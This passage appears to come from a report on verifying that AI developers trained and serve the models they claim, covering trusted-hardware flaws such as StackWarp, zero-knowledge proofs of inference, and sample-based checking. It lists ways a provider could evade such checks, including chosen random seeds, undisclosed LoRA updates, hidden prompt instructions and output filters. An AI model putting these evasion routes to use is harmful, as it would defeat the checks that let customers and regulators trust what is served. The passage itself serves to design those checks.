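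In January 2026, researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany published StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors. Whoever controlled a server's main software could use it to interfere with programs in the protected area without touching the hardware. AMD issued patches, but patches do not stop attacks like TEE.fail, which require physical access. A developer who trains on its own servers has that access, so trusted hardware works better if the machines belong to someone with no interest in helping the developer cheat.

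Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing AI chips might not withstand attacks by governments. As an alternative, they discuss attaching a separate security processor to each chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. They estimate that one version, which could be fitted to existing chips, could be ready for testing in less than two years. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that new custom chips would take six to ten years. They also object that a few companies control the designs, which would complicate an agreement between rival countries.

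### From the proved weights to the served model

Even if the proved run took place, the developer may offer customers a different model. When the weights are public, a customer can easily check this by computing the commitment from the downloaded file and comparing it with the final commitment in the proof. If the commitment includes a secret random value, the developer has to release that value too.

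Most commercial models run on the provider's computers, so customers see only the responses. The provider can prove that a response came from the committed weights, the customer's prompt and a fixed random seed. The seed matters because language models usually choose each token at random from several candidates. If the provider could choose the seed afterward, it might find one that makes the proved model give another model's response.

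Such proofs take too long to make for every response. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that zkLLM needs up to 15 minutes to prove one forward pass of a model with 13 billion parameters. Customers could instead wait until the provider has signed all the responses, then ask for proofs of a random sample. If the provider uses a different model for 1 percent of requests, checking 460 responses gives a 99 percent chance of catching it. At 15 minutes each, those proofs would take 115 hours, even if each response needed only one pass.

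The proof of training and the proof of the response must refer to the same weights. Providers often round the weights to fewer digits before serving a model, which changes the commitment, so they have to prove the rounding as well. As in training, an honestly computed response may differ from the proved one unless the GPU uses the same arithmetic as the proof.

Trusted hardware offers a faster check, but it has the weaknesses already described. The protected program hashes the weights when it loads them, and the chip signs the hash together with each response. Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar method for safety tests, to show that the evaluator is testing the model the company trained or offers to the public.

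Both methods have to cover everything that affects the response. A provider could load the proved weights and then add a small LoRA update trained on undeclared data. Hidden instructions in the prompt can also change the model's output, and a filter can replace that output before the customer sees it. The provider therefore has to commit to the complete serving program, including any added weights, instructions and filters, and prove or attest that this program produced the response.
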